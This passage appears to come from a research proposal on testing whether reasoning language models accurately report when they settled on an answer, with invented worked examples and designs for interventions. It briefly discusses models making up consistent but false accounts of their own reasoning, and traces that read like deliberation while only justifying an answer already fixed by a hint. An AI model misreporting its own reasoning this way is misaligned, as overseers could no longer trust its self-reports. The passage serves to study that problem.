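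The two measures won't agree on the exact sentence. Even when Scalena and colleagues trained probes on labels from forced answers, the probes identified the exact boundary sentence in only 27% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems and 4% of Qwen3-14B's. A tolerance of two or three sentences seems realistic. If the measures differ by more than that, researchers can record the range between them and treat any report inside it as neither right nor wrong.

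They should also record where the text first reveals the answer, which Zhang and colleagues call the answer onset, because a report might match the onset rather than the commitment point. The two can be far apart. Lorup (*Concise-9B*, 2026) forced answers every 2,048 tokens and found that 54–64% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came after its answer was fixed. Lorup also looked for explicit statements, such as "the answer is", and identified the first one after which all later statements gave the final answer. In both Qwen3.5-9B and a more concise version of it, only 5–11% of the reasoning came after that statement.

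### Choosing the observer

A weak observer would make the model look good, so the observer has to be as strong as possible. A useful starting point is the prompt in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), which instructs a judging model to mark the sentences in which another model commits to an answer and to leave out intermediate steps, questions and expressions of doubt. The judging model would still tend to find explicit statements, which come late, so at least one observer should be trained on other traces with measured commitment points.

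Even a trained observer will probably miss many of the steps that affect a model's answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, resampled 50 continuations after each step of a model's reasoning to see which steps changed its chance of reaching its final answer. In one trace, two steps in which the model rechecked its work looked almost alike, but one made no difference while the other raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Capable judging models identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score possible given the sampling noise. Training helped a lot on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less on traces that ended in a right one. A model with access to its earlier states would therefore have room to do better than an observer.

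One observer could be a different model, and another could be a fresh copy of the same model that reads the trace as someone else's text. The copy is a demanding comparison because it may compute much of the same internal state, so a tie wouldn't prove that the original lacks access to that state. But if the original beats only the different model, that may be because the two models read text differently, the problem Song and colleagues raised.

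A claim that the model does no better than an observer also needs a margin of error. If the difference between the model's error and the observer's has a standard deviation of 8 sentences across traces, the 95% margin on the average difference is about 1.1 sentences with 200 traces. Ferrara used an equivalence test, which shows that any advantage is smaller than a stated limit rather than merely failing to find one.

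### Scoring one trace

The numbers in this example are invented. The malaria trace has 40 sentences, and both measures put the commitment point at sentence 12. The model reports sentence 28, and an observer who reads the same text estimates sentence 27. In the calibration runs, the model's reports were 3 sentences too late on average.

raw error = 28 − 12 = +16

corrected error = (28 − 3) − 12 = +13

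observer's error = 27 − 12 = +15

The model's raw error is one sentence larger than the observer's. Its corrected error is two sentences smaller, but only because the observer's estimate wasn't corrected. The same correction can't be applied to the observer, because an injection leaves the text unchanged and a reader can't detect it. The comparison should therefore use raw errors, or subtract from each estimate the average lag found on other traces with measured commitment points.

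One trace can't show whether the reports follow the commitment point. Suppose the answers in three 40-sentence traces settled at sentences 5, 12 and 25:

| | Settled at 5 | Settled at 12 | Settled at 25 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 reports | 26 | 28 | 30 | +14 |
| Model 2 reports | 19 | 26 | 39 | +14 |

The average errors are the same, but Model 2 is always 14 sentences late, while Model 1 says something close to 28 whatever happened. To capture the difference, researchers can fit a line:

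report = a + b × measured point

For Model 2, b is 1, and for Model 1 it is about 0.2. Adding the observer's estimate to the equation as a term gives a stricter test. If b stays above zero, the reports contain information about the commitment point that this observer did not get from the text, though a better observer might have.

Average errors are also hard to interpret because the reported decision point can't fall outside the trace. If an answer was fixed before the first sentence, every wrong report will be too late, so on easy questions even a model that picked sentences at random would seem to have a large lag.

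### The disputed correction

Subtracting 3 assumes that the model misplaces its decisions by the same amount as it misplaces injected changes. Libet's skin-pulse correction depends on the same kind of assumption, but there is reason to doubt it for models. Models locate injections best in the first few layers, while Li and colleagues found that the answer's probability is near chance in those layers and often rises sharply only near the last ones. Models may therefore use different mechanisms to report the two kinds of event, with different errors.

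The average error of +3 might not be a lag. When a model is uncertain where the change occurred, its reports may shift towards a default sentence. If that default is sentence 25 and most of the injections came earlier, the average error will be positive. Reports of late decisions would then be too early, and subtracting 3 would make them worse. Runs with no injection, which Ferrara calls sham runs, show which sentence the model names by default. Spreading the injections evenly over the trace shows whether the error depends on position.

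It seems best to publish both errors and not to base any conclusion on the corrected one. The slope b does not have this problem, because subtracting 3 from every report leaves it unchanged.

### Changing the evidence before and after the reported point

In the worked example, the model reports deciding at sentence 28, but the measurement puts the decision at sentence 12. New evidence at sentence 20 should still affect the answer a lot if the report is right, and much less if the measurement is right.

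To test this, researchers could insert a mildly contrary fact, such as a blood result that slightly favours dengue, into copies of the trace at sentence 6, 20 or 34. They would then let the model continue from there and count how often its answer changes. If it changes in 30% of runs at sentence 6, 8% at sentence 20 and 7% at sentence 34, that would support the measured point. Rates of 30%, 29% and 8% would support the model's reported point. The fact has to be weak because a good model should abandon malaria after a conclusive negative test, even if it had already settled on that diagnosis.

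Each rate needs a baseline from a neutral sentence inserted in the same place, because some answers will change whenever the model generates a new continuation. As in the human evidence test, the fairest comparison keeps the evidence at one position, such as sentence 20, and contrasts traces where the model reports settling on its answer at sentence 28 with traces where it reports settling at sentence 12.

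Researchers could also edit facts already in the trace, as Scalena and colleagues did with numbers. But *Thought Branches* (2025) warns that a model may restate a removed statement later in its reasoning, so researchers would have to check whether the original fact reappears.

### Adding a late sentence that sounds like a decision

This intervention is meant to change the reported decision point without changing the measured one. Researchers take the same trace, insert "Right, that settles it, it's malaria" after sentence 33, keep the rest of the text, and ask the timing question again. The forced answers up to sentence 33 can't change, because the text before the insertion is the same. The researchers only need to check that the forced answer also stays the same after the insertion, so that the measured decision point is still sentence 12.

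If the report jumps from 28 to 34, the model is basing it on the wording. If it moves only to 31, the model may be combining the wording with other information, as people may have done when Banks and Isham showed them a delayed video of their own hand. The observer also reads the altered trace. If the observer's estimate jumps to 34 and the model's report hardly moves, the report depends less on the wording than the observer's estimate does.

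Two control sentences would help to interpret a shift in the reported decision point. The first is neutral, such as "It helps to list the symptoms together", and shows whether inserting any sentence at that place moves the reported point there. The second, such as "Right, that settles which test to order", sounds like a decision but concerns a side issue. If it moves the reported point as far as the original insertion did, the model is responding to the phrasing rather than to what the sentence is about.

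The model might also detect that it did not write the inserted sentence and ignore it for that reason. To make this less likely, researchers can generate many continuations from sentence 33 and insert a decision-like sentence from one of them. Inserting the sentence early would be a weaker test because an early "that settles it" might actually determine the answer.

### What each result would mean

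| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Reports stay near one position wherever the measured point is | The model has a stock reply, which will sometimes be right by chance |
| Reports follow the measured point, but no better than the observers' estimates do | The reports may be useful to someone who can't see the trace, but rereading would be enough to produce them |
| Reports follow the measured point with a steady lag | Users can subtract the lag, and the comparison with observers shows whether the text explains the reports |
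| Reports follow the measured point better than every observer's estimates and ignore the late sentence | This is the best evidence the design can give that the model draws on its earlier states |
| Reports move to the late sentence while the measured point stays | The model dates language that sounds like a decision |
| Reports follow confidence more closely than the measured point | The model is using sentence numbers as a scale for certainty |
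| Evidence loses its influence at the reported point and not at the measured one | The measurement is probably wrong, and the report may be right |
| The two measures are far apart | Reports that fall between them can't be scored |

### Planting a cause at a known sentence

The same design can test basis reports if researchers control when the cause appears. Suppose the model looks up a lab result during its reasoning, and the result arrives at sentence 8, 18 or 30 in different copies of the trace. Repeated runs with and without the result show whether it changes the answer from dengue to malaria. If it does, the commitment point should come no earlier than the result and should move with it.

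An accurate model would then report settling on its answer after the lab result arrived and would name the result as the reason. On other questions, where the symptoms already pointed clearly to malaria, the same result would make no difference, so the model should neither call it decisive nor report settling after it. The observer sees a similar lab result in both cases and has to work out whether it made a difference.

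A tester can also compare the two reports with each other. If a model says it settled on an answer at sentence 12 because of a result that first appeared at sentence 18, at least one of the reports is false, and the tester can see this without a probe. Consistent reports are weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can easily make up a consistent story.

A planted cause also gives a better calibration than an injection, because the model makes a real decision and we know the earliest point at which it could have made it. However, the cause is visible in the text.

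Researchers can also put the cause of an answer in the prompt, before the reasoning trace begins. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) measures how much reasoning a model has to write before its forced answers match its final one. When the prompt contains a hint that supplies the answer, they can match immediately, and the model may use its reasoning to justify an answer it already has, even though the trace still reads like deliberation. Without the hint, the match typically comes later. A model that says it decided "near the end" in both cases is not reporting when its answer settled.

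### Traces with no clear commitment point

Models settle on some answers gradually. When Qwen3-1.7B used its reasoning mode and got a mathematics problem wrong, Du and colleagues found that its chance of giving that wrong answer rose gradually in 59% of traces and suddenly in 24%. They called a rise sudden if a single step covered at least half of it. If the rise was gradual, any single sentence the model named as its decision point would be somewhat arbitrary. Researchers could instead ask the model for a range of sentences and compare it with the stretch over which the chance rose from, say, 25% to 75%.

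Other traces contain several switches. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the models' preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before they committed to one. Some traces never commit under the strict rule in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which requires every later forced answer to be correct. A model that names the place where malaria first took the lead may be describing a real switch, but not the last one. Asking the model to list every change of mind would reveal this. Researchers could then count how many of the listed changes fall within two sentences of a measured switch, and compare this count with the count for lists taken from other traces.

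Sometimes a model doesn't settle on an answer before it outputs one. Shkolnikov showed this for secret choices, and it can also happen at the end of a long trace. Suppose researchers sample the answer 20 times after the last sentence of a trace and get malaria 12 times and dengue 8 times. Random sampling then determined the answer, and the only correct reply to a question about when the model decided is "not until I answered". Traces like this make good catch trials, because a model that names a sentence is reporting a decision that didn't happen there.

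A model is most likely to pass the test falsely by copying its report from phrases in the trace, because some phrases do mark real decisions. More often, they come too late. In *The belief-action gap*, words naming the chosen direction appeared 29 times before commitment and 1,751 times after it. The late-sentence test detects copying directly, but researchers can also examine traces with nothing obvious to copy. In Lorup's data, only 30–61% of traces contained a lasting statement of the answer before the end. If a model's reports match the commitment point in traces with such a statement but not in the rest, the model was probably finding the statement and reporting its position.
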